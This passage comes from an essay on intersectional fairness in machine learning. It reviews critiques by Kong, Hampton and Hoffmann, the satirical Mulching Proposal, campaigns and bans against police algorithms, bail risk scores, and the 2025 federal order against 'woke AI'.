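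Kong objects that focusing on parity leads people to look at race and gender instead of racism and sexism. An engineer who asks why face software failed on darker-skinned women may conclude that the training photographs included too few of them, and add more. Kong also asks who chose the photographs. Perhaps they were low-paid online workers who thought of white men as typical people and risked losing work if they questioned their instructions. Perhaps nobody at the company noticed the shortage because few of its engineers were Black women or had studied racial stereotypes. Kong draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that well-meaning people sustain oppression through ordinary habits, rules and jobs.

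This account doesn't require anyone to have intended harm, so it avoids Hampton's problem with intent. But Kong offers the chain of causes only as a possibility, with no evidence about the people who collected the photographs for these products. Microsoft also corrected most of its errors on darker-skinned women without waiting for society to change. Kong's explanation is more useful for predicting which people the next product will fail.

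Kong next objects that researchers who want parity have no good place to stop dividing people into groups. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, more than a billion, and many groups would contain one person or nobody. A measure that treats each person as a separate group can't detect racism or sexism. If researchers stop earlier, they choose some groups and ignore others, a fault that Kearns and colleagues called fairness gerrymandering. Kearns and colleagues stop at groups that are large enough to measure and simple enough to define. Kong replies that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression it suffers.

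Suppose a hiring program learns from 25 years of records that the company rarely promoted Asian women. It also learns that Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees did better than Asian men with American citizenship and West Coast degrees. Kong asks whether the second gap is a coincidence or a sign that the men who did worse need protection too. The two gaps could be the same size, so comparing their sizes can't answer the question. Testing only legally protected attributes doesn't answer it either, since American law only recently began to protect sexual orientation and gender identity.

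The theory of oppression that Kong recommends can resolve this difficulty. An auditor can protect Asian women because there is independent evidence of racism and sexism, and leave out the West Coast graduates until someone finds a comparable pattern. People can dispute that choice, but it isn't arbitrary. The Auditor program of Kearns and colleagues can find gaps that nobody expected, and a historian or lawyer can then help work out which ones reflect mistreatment. None of this can do much for people whom the data leaves out. Kong points to the airport scanner Costanza-Chock describes, which had no category for non-binary passengers, so nobody could have compared their rate of false alarms with anyone else's.

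Kong's last objection is that equal rates can be unfair. According to a 2018 survey, Black people held 1.1% of American philosophy doctorates, compared with 8.8% of doctorates in all subjects. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a doctoral programme, and an algorithm admits a third of each group, or 10 white men and 1 Black woman. The admission rates are equal, but the department stays almost as white and male as before. Kong thinks the algorithm may need to admit two of the Black women, or all three.

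This remedy would be unfair under Foulds and colleagues' formula. If the programme admits two of the three Black women, their chance of admission is twice the white men's. This gives an ε of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, about three times the 0.22 that corresponds to the 80% rule. An American university would also have a legal problem, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

A higher admission rate for Black women is still a distribution with a different target, although Kong uses the example to argue for looking beyond distribution. The argument is stronger on what admission rates leave out. Black women in philosophy have few Black women professors to mentor them, and white male departments may not take Black feminist thought seriously, so some students may leave after the algorithm admits them.

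Equal rates also leave out people who never apply. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, notes that a fairness metric may equalise one opportunity at one moment, and only among people already in a position to seek it. The firm in the hiring example could select 30% of its Black women applicants without learning why only 100 of its 1,000 applicants were Black women.

### How fairness researchers have used the idea

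Ovalle and colleagues tried to measure the tendency in the field that Kong describes. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", took 75 relevant results, and kept 30 papers from AI conferences, journals and books. Only 22 of the 30 cited the literature on intersectionality. The reviewers took six tenets of intersectionality from a book by Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge and wrote three or four questions about each, such as whether a paper mentions power. They counted a paper as engaging with a tenet if it answered at least one of that tenet's questions, even implicitly.

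| Tenet | What it asks of fairness researchers | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | To deal with many overlapping groups and needs | 97% |
| Social inequality | To explain how inequalities arise | 83% |
| Social justice | To act on what they find | 83% |
| Relationality | To trace how categories, institutions and their own choices affect one another | 60% |
| Social context | To take account of place and history | 57% |
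| Social power | To ask who makes the decisions and who gains from them | 53% |

Even the 53% for power is generous, because a paper needed to answer only one question about a tenet to be counted. When Ovalle and colleagues counted only papers that answered three or more, relationality fell from 60% to 7% (18 papers to 2). They describe complexity's 20-point fall as the largest, but by their own figures relationality fell by 53 points.

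Of the papers that cited the literature on intersectionality, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of the rest. Reading that literature may have changed what researchers wrote, or researchers who already cared about power may have been more likely to read it. Of the papers that traced bias only to the data or the model, 30% discussed social context, compared with 73% of those that traced it to society.

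The examples are more telling than the percentages. In one paper, researchers created an "intersectional" variable by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns. In another, researchers guessed employees' genders from their first names. Ovalle and colleagues also complain that a paper on differential fairness, the measure devised by Foulds and colleagues, mentions "interlocking systems of power" in its abstract but never discusses power again. This is harsh, because Foulds and colleagues defend ignoring qualifications on the ground that poverty and racism shape people's recorded merit, which is a claim about power even if they don't use the word.

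Turcios, Smith, Boyd and colleagues (2025) found a similar result when they looked closely at a few projects. In *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, they began with 23 papers on machine learning and chose three that drew on the Combahee River Collective, Crenshaw and Collins. One project made predictions from US census data, another ran design workshops, and the third analysed the language of nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. Turcios and colleagues judged the projects on 17 criteria, three of which did not apply to the workshops. Of the remaining 48 judgements, one was a full match, for the workshops' attention to the effects of machine learning on society.

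The census project fared worst. Its researchers trained a program on data about white women and Black men to predict outcomes for Black women, much as Foulds and colleagues estimate rates for small groups from larger ones. They also moved people whose race was recorded as "Other" into whichever racial group their data most resembled. Turcios and colleagues object that race and gender shape each other, so researchers can't infer Black women's experience from other people's.

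Turcios and colleagues object persuasively to reassigning people's race, which erases the group that the audit was supposed to examine. But their standard may be too strict to guide anyone, since three sympathetic projects all fail it. Under one criterion, researchers should not fit people rigidly into equations, which every statistical study does to some extent. Turcios and colleagues call their framework preliminary and plan to test it on more projects.

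### What a measured gap can start

Neither group of reviewers wants to abandon measurement. Ovalle and colleagues think adding up categories is useful when it leads researchers to examine the structures behind them.

The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues shows how this can happen. They began with the finding that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They traced this gap to the software's use of cost as a stand-in for need, and then considered possible reasons why less money was spent on Black patients. Someone who began with the history of racism in American medicine might have reached the same explanation, but would not have known which variable the manufacturer should change.

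*Gender Shades* also connected error rates to power. Ovalle and colleagues praise it for recognising that police use face recognition on Black communities more than on others. They criticise later researchers who cited it as a source on intersectionality when it was a study of combined groups, and who only compared such groups themselves.

Better metrics can capture some of what equal results leave out. Although Turcios and colleagues criticised the census project, they credited it with a test for hierarchy. Suppose the records show that white men are most often high earners, followed by Black men, white women and Black women. A classifier correctly identifies 80%, 79%, 78% and 77% of the high earners in these groups. An ordinary audit would pass it because the gaps are tiny. The project's test compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 when two rankings agree completely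 and −1 when they are opposite. Here tau is 1 because the classifier's success rates follow the same order as the groups' shares of high earners. If the rates had been 78%, 80%, 77% and 79%, the gaps would have been just as small, but tau would have been 0.

This test can show that a system preserves a ranking, but not where the ranking came from or whether the system should exist. Kong and Ovalle are right that subgroup rates are only a small part of an intersectional analysis. Such an analysis can still use the rates as evidence, provided it goes beyond calculating them.

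### A fair system for killing people

In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) used satire to argue that a harmful system can pass every test. They wrote it as an ordinary research paper about an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food. Its software searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties and uses photographs to pick out those who look over 60. Drones then collect them.

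The supposed researchers check the software for fairness on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, who consented through their employment contracts. It selects white cis men far more often than anyone else. The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, and the researchers report "far fairer results". The full tables cover 30 groups, including these:

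| Group | Selected for killing before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White cis men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cis women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| White non-binary people | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Black trans women | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Latino cis men | 16.9% | 56.9% |

The rate rose for 29 of the 30 groups and fell for none. White cis men went from the highest rate to the fourth lowest, although their chance of being killed did not change. Under Foulds and colleagues' formula, this would be a great improvement, because the largest ratio between two groups falls from about 64 to 1.4 and ε falls from 4.15 to 0.32. Since 0.32 is still above the 80% rule's threshold of 0.22, a strict auditor would ask the engineers to collect more data.

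This scores well under the formula because the formula compares groups' rates with one another, regardless of how high they are. A program that killed nobody would also have equal rates. A rule that no group's rate may rise would have blocked the company's correction but allowed the original program, which selected 44.6% of white cis men. Computer scientists could instead set a maximum rate for every group, but someone would have to choose it. For killing people the only acceptable maximum is zero, and that conclusion comes from a moral judgement about the program's purpose.

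The company also does well on accountability and transparency, the two values the field usually groups with fairness. A drone gives each victim ten seconds to object and connects those who do to a customer service operator. Relatives get 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company sells them a replacement elderly person at a discount. Victims can see their scores on each variable, including the number of Christmas cards they received from relatives. Managers like the openness because it is free advertising. A public website where people can test the software also brings in more data.

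In 2026, two of the satire's writers, Keyes and Hutson, published a sequel with new co-authors, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers were then trying to make chatbots reflect the values of different communities, a goal known as pluralistic alignment. In the sequel, the company no longer tries to treat groups equally. It asks each of 32 communities whom they would like to kill and measures how closely the software follows their wishes. The error for immigrants, disabled people and political dissidents is never more than 0.03. In a footnote, the writers say they don't consider all work on alignment evil, but they doubt that treating values as a technical problem is enough if the same method can serve a harmful system. Consulting communities doesn't make up for what equal treatment leaves out, because it doesn't protect people whom a community despises.

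Both satires prove that passing the tests doesn't make a system acceptable, since one imaginary counterexample is logically enough. They can't show which real systems resemble the company's. Readers condemn the company's system because they already oppose murder, but people disagree about whether software should help to screen reports of child abuse. Anyone who thinks a real system is like the satirical one has to argue for the comparison.

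### Hampton on policing and prison

Hampton makes that argument about policing and prisons. She asks readers to imagine that the police use an algorithm to target white men in large numbers, and that researchers then apply a fairness formula to see whether people of colour suffer at the same rate. She asks whether she or any other person of colour would want the algorithm to become "fair" by targeting them too. Her answer is "Hell NO!", because she doesn't want the police state to target anybody.

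Hampton reverses the usual races so that equality can come only from spreading the harm. In reality, police could equalise their attention by directing less of it at Black neighbourhoods, which is probably what most people who call for fairer policing mean. The formula gives the same score either way. Her example is therefore better evidence that reformers must say which rates should fall than that equality in policing is worthless.

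Hampton's main target is the debate over software that predicts whether defendants will commit more crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such program, COMPAS, wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white defendants. Researchers responded by debating which definition of fairness such a program should meet. Hampton is disgusted that mostly white male academics compare equations in comfortable homes while Black and Indigenous people sit in tiny cells. She argues that the debate legitimises both the software and the courts that use it.

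The equations can also carry unfair policing into the result, because courts learn whom the police arrested again and not who reoffended. Take two groups of 1,000 released defendants, and suppose that 300 people in each commit another crime. Police watch the first group closely and arrest 200 of its reoffenders, but they arrest only 100 in the second group. A perfect program flags exactly the 300 reoffenders in each group. An auditor who relies on arrest records would find these false positive rates:

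- Heavily policed group: 100 flagged among the 800 people not arrested again, or 12.5%.
- Lightly policed group: 200 flagged among the 900 people not arrested again, or 22.2%.

The auditor would conclude that the perfect program is biased against the lightly policed group. To equalise the rates, engineers would have to flag fewer people in that group or more people in the heavily policed one.

Hampton distrusts transparency and accountability for similar reasons. If immigration officers used face recognition software with public code, she writes, this would not help parents whom they had separated from their children. Defendants could use published code to challenge a risk score, but she doesn't expect judges to listen. She adds that judges have dismissed statistics showing that most people on death row are Black. The proportion is closer to two fifths, but *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) supports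 her general point. The Supreme Court assumed that a study of racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences was sound, but still upheld a Black man's sentence because he had not proved that anyone discriminated against him in particular.

### Hoffmann on bad actors and bad algorithms

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) criticizes American discrimination law for the kind of reasoning used in *McCleskey*. She relies on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that courts treated discrimination as the misconduct of particular people. Victims had to isolate a blameworthy act and show exactly what harm it caused. Courts did not consider the other conditions that kept victims poor or out of work, even if they could not get ahead unless those conditions changed.

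Hoffmann thinks that fairness researchers have copied this way of thinking, replacing the bad actor with bad data or a bad algorithm. They look for the faulty component, correct it, and treat the surrounding society as outside their responsibility. This approach would have missed the harm done by the layoff rule at the St. Louis plant. An engineer could have searched the rule without finding an error, because the harm came from earlier hiring.

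She also objects that discrimination law and fairness research concentrate on a limited set of goods, such as rights, opportunities and wealth. The search results that Noble saw in 2011 did not directly deprive Black girls of any of these. Kong quotes Hoffmann's remark that apologies and small corrections "ring hollow in the face of attacks on one's dignity". A researcher could count how often a search for a group's name returns pornography, but equal counts would be a strange goal, because they could be reached by returning as much pornography for white girls as for Black girls, which would insult more people.

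The comparison with the law supports making some use of fairness tests as well as criticising them. Title VII did not end racism, but it let DeGraffenreid take General Motors to court, and Crenshaw criticised how judges applied it because she wanted it to protect Black women. Someone who accepts all of Hoffmann's objections could still want a law requiring audits, as long as nobody treats a passed audit as proof of justice.

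### Whether audits make bad systems look legitimate

The satires and Hampton's example show that fairness metrics are insufficient. Hampton goes further, claiming that reformist fairness work "serves to perpetuate algorithmic oppression", and Keyes and colleagues suggest that researchers who do such work give a company "the stamp of scientific approval". This stronger claim needs evidence that audits help bad systems survive or spread.

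Some evidence suggests that companies and agencies treat a passed bias test as enough to justify using an algorithm. When users complained about Twitter's cropping software in 2020, the company first defended it by saying it had tested the software for bias before launch. In Allegheny County, staff followed the less biased housing score more closely than the old one, though they may have had other reasons to trust it. Racial gaps in services did not shrink to match. Governments also encourage companies and agencies to treat a passed test as enough when their rules address whether an algorithm is biased but not whether anyone should use it.

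There is also evidence that audits can lead companies to withdraw the systems they examine. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing a survey on intersectional fairness, reports that public scrutiny of face recognition errors on Black women brought bad press, which led companies to pull back their systems. IBM left that market in 2020, but it announced this during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most part of the reason. Twitter's own study of its cropping software helped persuade the company to remove the software. Hampton herself accepts that "naming and shaming" has a place.

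Most of these audits hurt a company because it failed them. A company that passes can cite the result to its critics, as Twitter thought it could in 2020. The satire is about a company that corrects its fault and tests again. The closest real case is Microsoft's gender-labelling software, which the company kept offering for nearly four years after its results improved in 2018. Microsoft eventually withdrew it despite those results, when accuracy was no longer the main complaint.

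These well-known cases are too few to show what audits usually do. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same description of a risk-scoring tool, telling half of them that it had passed a fairness audit, and asking them all whether they would buy it and what limits they would set. If the audit made officials more willing to buy tools they would otherwise have rejected as unjust, Hampton would be right about its effect. For now, the evidence supports a narrower warning that a passed audit can help a harmful system when officials or the public think it settles whether the system should exist.

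### Who asks whether the use is justified

Fairness researchers can answer that their metrics were never meant to settle that question. On this view, the metrics are designed to test whether a system treats groups equally, on the assumption that someone has already found a good reason to use it. Similarly, a food inspector who checks that a shop's scales are accurate does not approve of everything the shop sells. The mulching company's conduct would therefore not be the fault of the metrics.

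The answer correctly describes what the formulas mean, but it is a weaker excuse for researchers, because they choose which systems to work on. Foulds and colleagues tested one of their methods by predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. Ovalle and colleagues object that this task serves only to uphold a system of selective policing and punishment. If hundreds of papers use the same data because it is public and convenient for testing a formula, prediction comes to look like a normal part of sentencing without any of the researchers having had to defend it.

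The justification cannot always come first either, because it sometimes depends on the measurements. Hospitals use software to allocate extra nurses because it is supposed to find the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it was failing to do so for Black patients, so their audit tested the justification itself. In the mulching case, no measurement could have justified the system, so the researchers should have refused the job.

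Kong expects computer scientists to say that these questions lie outside their field, and agrees that they can't end oppression alone. But Kong wants them to discuss each system's purpose with the people it will affect, including defendants and prisoners, before they build it. For software that predicts reoffending, they would ask whether courts want to lengthen sentences or help people escape the poverty, violence and addiction that may lead to new crimes. If a high score brought drug treatment or housing, people the program overlooked would miss out on that help, and unequal error rates would matter as they did for the hospital's patients. But if refusing treatment meant going to prison, the score would be a threat again, even if the program made equally few mistakes about every group.

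## Reform, refusal and abolition in practice

Kong wants people to discuss a system's purpose before anyone builds it. Hampton already rejects some purposes, and would allow no surveillance of citizens, no technology that delivers marginalised people to the police or prisons, and no autonomous weapons. She would end predictive policing even if it were accurate and treated every group equally, because she thinks nobody can reform tools descended from slavery and colonialism. For the technology that remains, she wants affected communities to choose the problems and lead the design, and developers to use people's data only with their consent.

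### Hampton's conditions

Hampton's strictest rule would forbid any technology that benefits the majority but harms a few, because she expects the few to be oppressed people. Taken literally, this would forbid even the corrected hospital software, since any program that ranks patients will rank some too low. A workable version would compare the harm with what happens to the same people without the technology.

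Consent is easier to turn into law. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get written permission before collecting face measurements. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under this law. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face search engine, agreed to stop selling access to most American companies, and to stop selling it to Illinois police for five years. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) propose consent as a new principle for AI research.

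Consent works less well as a rule for audits. Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of almost 50,000 patients to show that hospital software was overlooking sick Black people. If patients could have withheld their records, those who distrusted doctors might have done so most often, and the audit could have missed part of the problem.

The difficulty with community control is that a community may not want what abolitionists want. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 2020, 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. Hampton could reply that people ask for police because nobody offers them another form of safety. But if she overrules them, she is assuming she knows best, which is what she tells engineers not to do.

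In *Are we in a Burning House?*, Oduro also wants Black women to steer AI policy. She borrows "Black Women Best", the economist Janelle Jones's principle that economic policy should make Black women central beneficiaries. Oduro says that applying it to AI would mean banning or limiting face recognition instead of collecting more data to improve it. She developed the idea in conversation with four Black women and by email with a fifth. She describes their views as a starting point, and they can't replace a wider consultation.

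Distrust can also make it hard to begin consultation. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes an attempt to design AI with people who work to end prisons, and reports that past harms have made marginalised communities reluctant to adopt AI.

### A bail app and a test for infection

Hampton gives two examples of technology that oppressed people have built for themselves. The first is Appolition, which Kortney Ziegler, a Black trans entrepreneur, and Tiffany Mikell launched in November 2017. American courts often let defendants leave jail before trial only if they pay bail, which they get back if they return to court. The app rounded up its users' purchases to the next dollar and passed the change to funds that paid other people's bail.

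In its first year Appolition had 8,000 users and raised about $140,000, or about $3,100 for each of the 45 people it freed, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Innovation at the intersection* (2024). The economists Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that, among defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, release before trial made people less likely to be convicted, mainly because fewer pleaded guilty, and more likely to have a formal job later.

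But American jails hold more than 400,000 people awaiting trial, and the app left the bail system as it was. Ziegler called the app a "tiny dent" and not a perfect route to abolition, according to NewsOne's *Bail App Creator Kortney Ziegler Helps End Incarceration Injustices*. By 2024 he was running WellMoney, which gives people money for emergencies such as rent or car repairs.

The second example is the Her Health BVKit, developed by five Ugandan women who called themselves Team Code Gurus. It tests for bacterial vaginosis, a common infection that raises the risk of catching HIV. A woman dips a sensor into a urine sample, and the sensor sends the reading to a phone app, which lists nearby doctors if it detects a problem. One of the founders, Nanyombi Margaret Pearl, told Okoye in *The Startup Tackling Women's Health in Uganda* that the team wanted at least 95% accuracy before releasing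 the kit. She also said they lacked the money to finish the hardware and had received no government support.

Prototypes for Humanity's *BVKit* (2017) explains that the sensor measures acidity. Doctors use vaginal acidity as one sign of the infection, but diet also changes the acidity of urine, so the kit needed a clinical trial. There is no public sign that it had a trial or went on sale. Four years later, Hampton presented it as a model while still describing what the team "planned" to do.

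The two projects support her claim that people close to a problem notice needs that large companies ignore. They also show why she asks for funding. Community ownership let both teams decide what to build, but it did not provide the money to run a trial or keep an app growing.

### Design justice, reparation and refusal

Hampton takes much of her method from the Design Justice Network, a group of designers and organisers whose ten principles Sasha Costanza-Chock explains in *Design Justice*. The principles ask designers to:

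- put first the voices of people whom the outcome directly affects
- judge a design by its effect on the community, whatever the designer intended
- act as facilitators, treating everyone as an expert on their own life
- look for what already works locally before proposing anything new
- aim for results that the community leads and controls.

Costanza-Chock objects to "universal" design because in practice it tends to mean design for the majority. If the airport scanner's designers had followed design justice principles, they would have asked trans passengers, Black women and people with disabilities how searches affect them before building templates of male and female bodies. Those passengers might have asked for a scanner without templates, or for fewer searches. The principles help much less when the people affected disagree. For example, trans passengers want fewer false alarms, while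 nervous flyers may want more thorough checks.

Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed a more direct remedy in their 2021 article *Algorithmic Reparation*. They argue that fairness research tries to make programs neutral, as if society already rewarded people on merit and discrimination were an exception. They want programs that favour groups disadvantaged by past discrimination, and would scrap any that can't be made to do this.

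Mortgage lending shows the difference between ignoring race and repairing past exclusion. Suppose two families earn the same, have each saved $15,000, and want a $300,000 house that needs a 20% deposit, or $60,000. One family also inherited $50,000 from grandparents who bought a home in 1955 in a suburb that refused Black buyers, so it has $65,000 and gets the loan. The other family, whose grandparents were turned away from that suburb, does not. A program that ignores race applies the same rule to both families and repeats the exclusion. A reparative lender would make up some of the missing inheritance. In 2022 Wonyoung So, Catherine D'Ignazio and colleagues used lending data and old census records to estimate the cost of such housing reparations, but they did not test the scheme on borrowers.

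Someone still has to decide who qualifies, how much they are owed, and whether a bank or the state should pay. The lender would also have to record each customer's race. Using the same approach to repair the harm done to trans people would require a list of trans people, which Os Keyes fears. American law has let lenders run special programmes for disadvantaged groups, but in November 2025 the government proposed to stop commercial lenders from basing them on race or sex.

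In the magazine Real Life, Keyes refuses to train data scientists and advises readers not to participate in data systems and to build "counterpower", meaning other ways of living and knowing. Keyes doesn't condemn queer people who take data science jobs, since they need to earn a living. Refusal suits people who have something the institution needs. Some of Amazon's delivery drivers, for example, put stickers over the cameras that watched them. Defendants can't block a risk score in the same way, and Hampton, citing Benjamin and Keyes, accepts that people are not equally able to refuse.

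Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation of queer researchers that began in 2017, combines refusal with participation. It runs workshops at the main AI conferences, helps queer students pay graduate application fees, and presses publishers to let trans researchers change their names on old papers. In 2021, after Google parted with Timnit Gebru, Queer in AI, Black in AI and another group announced that they would no longer take the company's money. In a 2023 case study, the organisers described their work and acknowledged that it depends on volunteers. The study is a self-assessment, and nobody independent has measured the group's results.

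### How campaigns end an algorithm

Organised campaigns can achieve more than individual refusal. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against systems in nine fields, including social media, hiring, health care and law enforcement, and found that 24 of the systems had been abandoned.

 

That figure is not a success rate, because the researchers chose well-documented cases and counted a system as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it.

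Owners gave up consumer products fastest. Customers know they are using a chatbot and can complain in public, while people scored by an agency may never learn that the score exists. Most owners who dropped a system did so by choice, often after press coverage. Oregon had been testing a child welfare tool for four years when the Associated Press reported on it, and within two weeks officials decided to stop. Lawsuits took years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets had been cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

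Hampton quotes Audre Lorde's warning that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house and applies it to reformist research. The campaigns, however, suggest that measurement can help abolitionists. Johnson and colleagues found that large audits were highly effective at getting systems dropped, and that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they suspended face recognition.

Ending a system rarely repaired the damage, because most owners did not reopen past decisions or compensate anyone. There were exceptions. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud, and Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others. These payments are narrower than the reparation Davis and colleagues want, because they cover the harm done by the algorithm but not the history behind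 it.

### Police tools after the bans

Several police forces have dropped predictive policing. Chicago retired a list that scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. The research organisation RAND had studied an early version and found that people on it were no less likely to be shot but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol software in 2020, citing cost. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing the same year.

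A city that cancels a contract protects its own residents, but the vendor can still sell elsewhere. When Palo Alto cancelled its contract, PredPol still had contracts with dozens of other cities. The company later changed its name to Geolitica and its slogan to "Data-Driven Community Policing", and in 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of its technology.

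San Francisco became the first American city to ban police face recognition in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking other forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police admitted to five requests, none of which produced a match. Austin's officers received results at least 13 times.

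New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Politico reviewed the first year of searches and found that almost all concerned Black suspects and most failed to identify anyone. In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that the city's police had also been receiving live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, which the new rules did not appear to permit. Police unions and conservative groups have lobbied against bans, and city bans don't bind federal officers. In 2025 immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces.

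Companies also withdrew in June 2020. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its face-matching service for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law governing it. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview kept selling, so police had fewer products to choose from but could still use facial recognition.

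No study appears to have measured how the bans affected arrests or crime. The criminologist Thaddeus Johnson has led two studies of what happens when police adopt face recognition. The first, in 2022, linked it to wider racial gaps in arrests, but the second, in 2024, linked it to fewer homicides, with no wider racial gap in arrests for violence. Cities choose whether to adopt the software, so other differences between cities could explain either study's results.

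### Whether people decide better

The main objection to removing a tool is that people must then make the decisions, and they are biased as well. The most detailed evidence comes from bail, where Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated that discrimination explained about two thirds of the gap between New York City judges' release rates for white and Black defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues asked in 2018 whether a program could do better than those judges. Nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released, a problem that *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) calls unavoidable in this field. The researchers partly got around it by starting with people whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was known. The program picked the riskiest to jail until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. The researchers then compared the crimes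 of the people it left free with the crimes of those strict judges had released. In their full simulation, the program could cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without more crime, while reducing racial disparities.

Results in real courts have not matched the simulation, because judges decide what to do with the score. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider one. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose slightly, then fell back as judges returned to old habits. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the recommended leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that seeing a score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have been worse.

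Human discretion sometimes protects people. Johnson and colleagues report that some buyers wanted software because leasing agents or nurses had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut care. In Arkansas, a disabled person whose hours of care had been cut asked the state to switch the algorithm off and go back to human assessors. So removing a tool can help or harm, depending on who takes over and what their employer asks of them.

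Abolitionists reply that both sides of this comparison accept the use of jail. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that risk scores legitimise mass incarceration even when they bring small improvements, and that ending cash bail and pretrial detention would be a better reform. Two states offer a partial test.

New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017 and gave judges a risk score instead. On a day in October 2018, its jails held about 6,000 fewer people than on the same day in 2012, including about 3,000 fewer Black people. Black people still made up 54% of those in jail, so a fairness test based only on racial shares would have shown no progress.

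Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023. Williams (2025) describes how abolitionists there combined lobbying and lawsuits with protests that shut down courtrooms. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago found that jail populations fell in the first year and that courts issued warrants for missed hearings no more often than before. This is good evidence that a state can remove an institution's rule and not just the software that applies it. However, judges can still detain people before trial if they consider them dangerous, so it still matters how accurately and fairly they judge danger.

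The argument for abolition is weaker for services that people need. Ending cash bail frees defendants from a payment, but ending child protection would leave some children with violent parents. The practical choice in such services is between better and worse ways of making decisions. In the Colorado trial, a score reduced both injuries and needless investigations of Black children, which is a reason to keep some tools.

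### The order against "woke AI"

Since 2025 the federal government has opposed both reformers and abolitionists. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritising cases based on disparate impact, the legal idea that a neutral rule can discriminate through its results. Group fairness tests and the 80% rule both rely on that idea.

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a threat to reliable AI, and it includes under that heading the incorporation into AI of concepts such as "intersectionality", critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. It does not define intersectionality. Federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the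 user asks for them or can easily see them.

According to the order, taxpayers should not fund models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda, and its supporters can point to a real example. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Vikings and of women of colour as American senators in the 1800s, and Google apologised and suspended the feature. Black feminists also have reason to dislike such pictures, because showing Black women as senators in the 1800s hides their exclusion from the Senate.

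The argument is weaker against intersectionality itself. Crenshaw claims that a court can miss discrimination against Black women by looking at race and sex separately. That is a factual claim, and the example of the hiring firm shows how it can be true. A model that avoided the idea would describe *DeGraffenreid* less accurately. The order doesn't forbid models from explaining the concept to someone who asks, but a cautious company might train its models to avoid the subject.

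By late 2026, the order's clearest effects are on contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the neutrality requirement into their purchases of language models and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. It is harder to establish whether the models have changed, because companies retrain them for many reasons that they seldom publish. The order covers only what the government buys, so it leaves city bans on face recognition in place. Hampton hoped public money would let Black, queer, trans and disabled scientists pursue their own research, but that had already become less likely after the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants related to diversity in April 2025.
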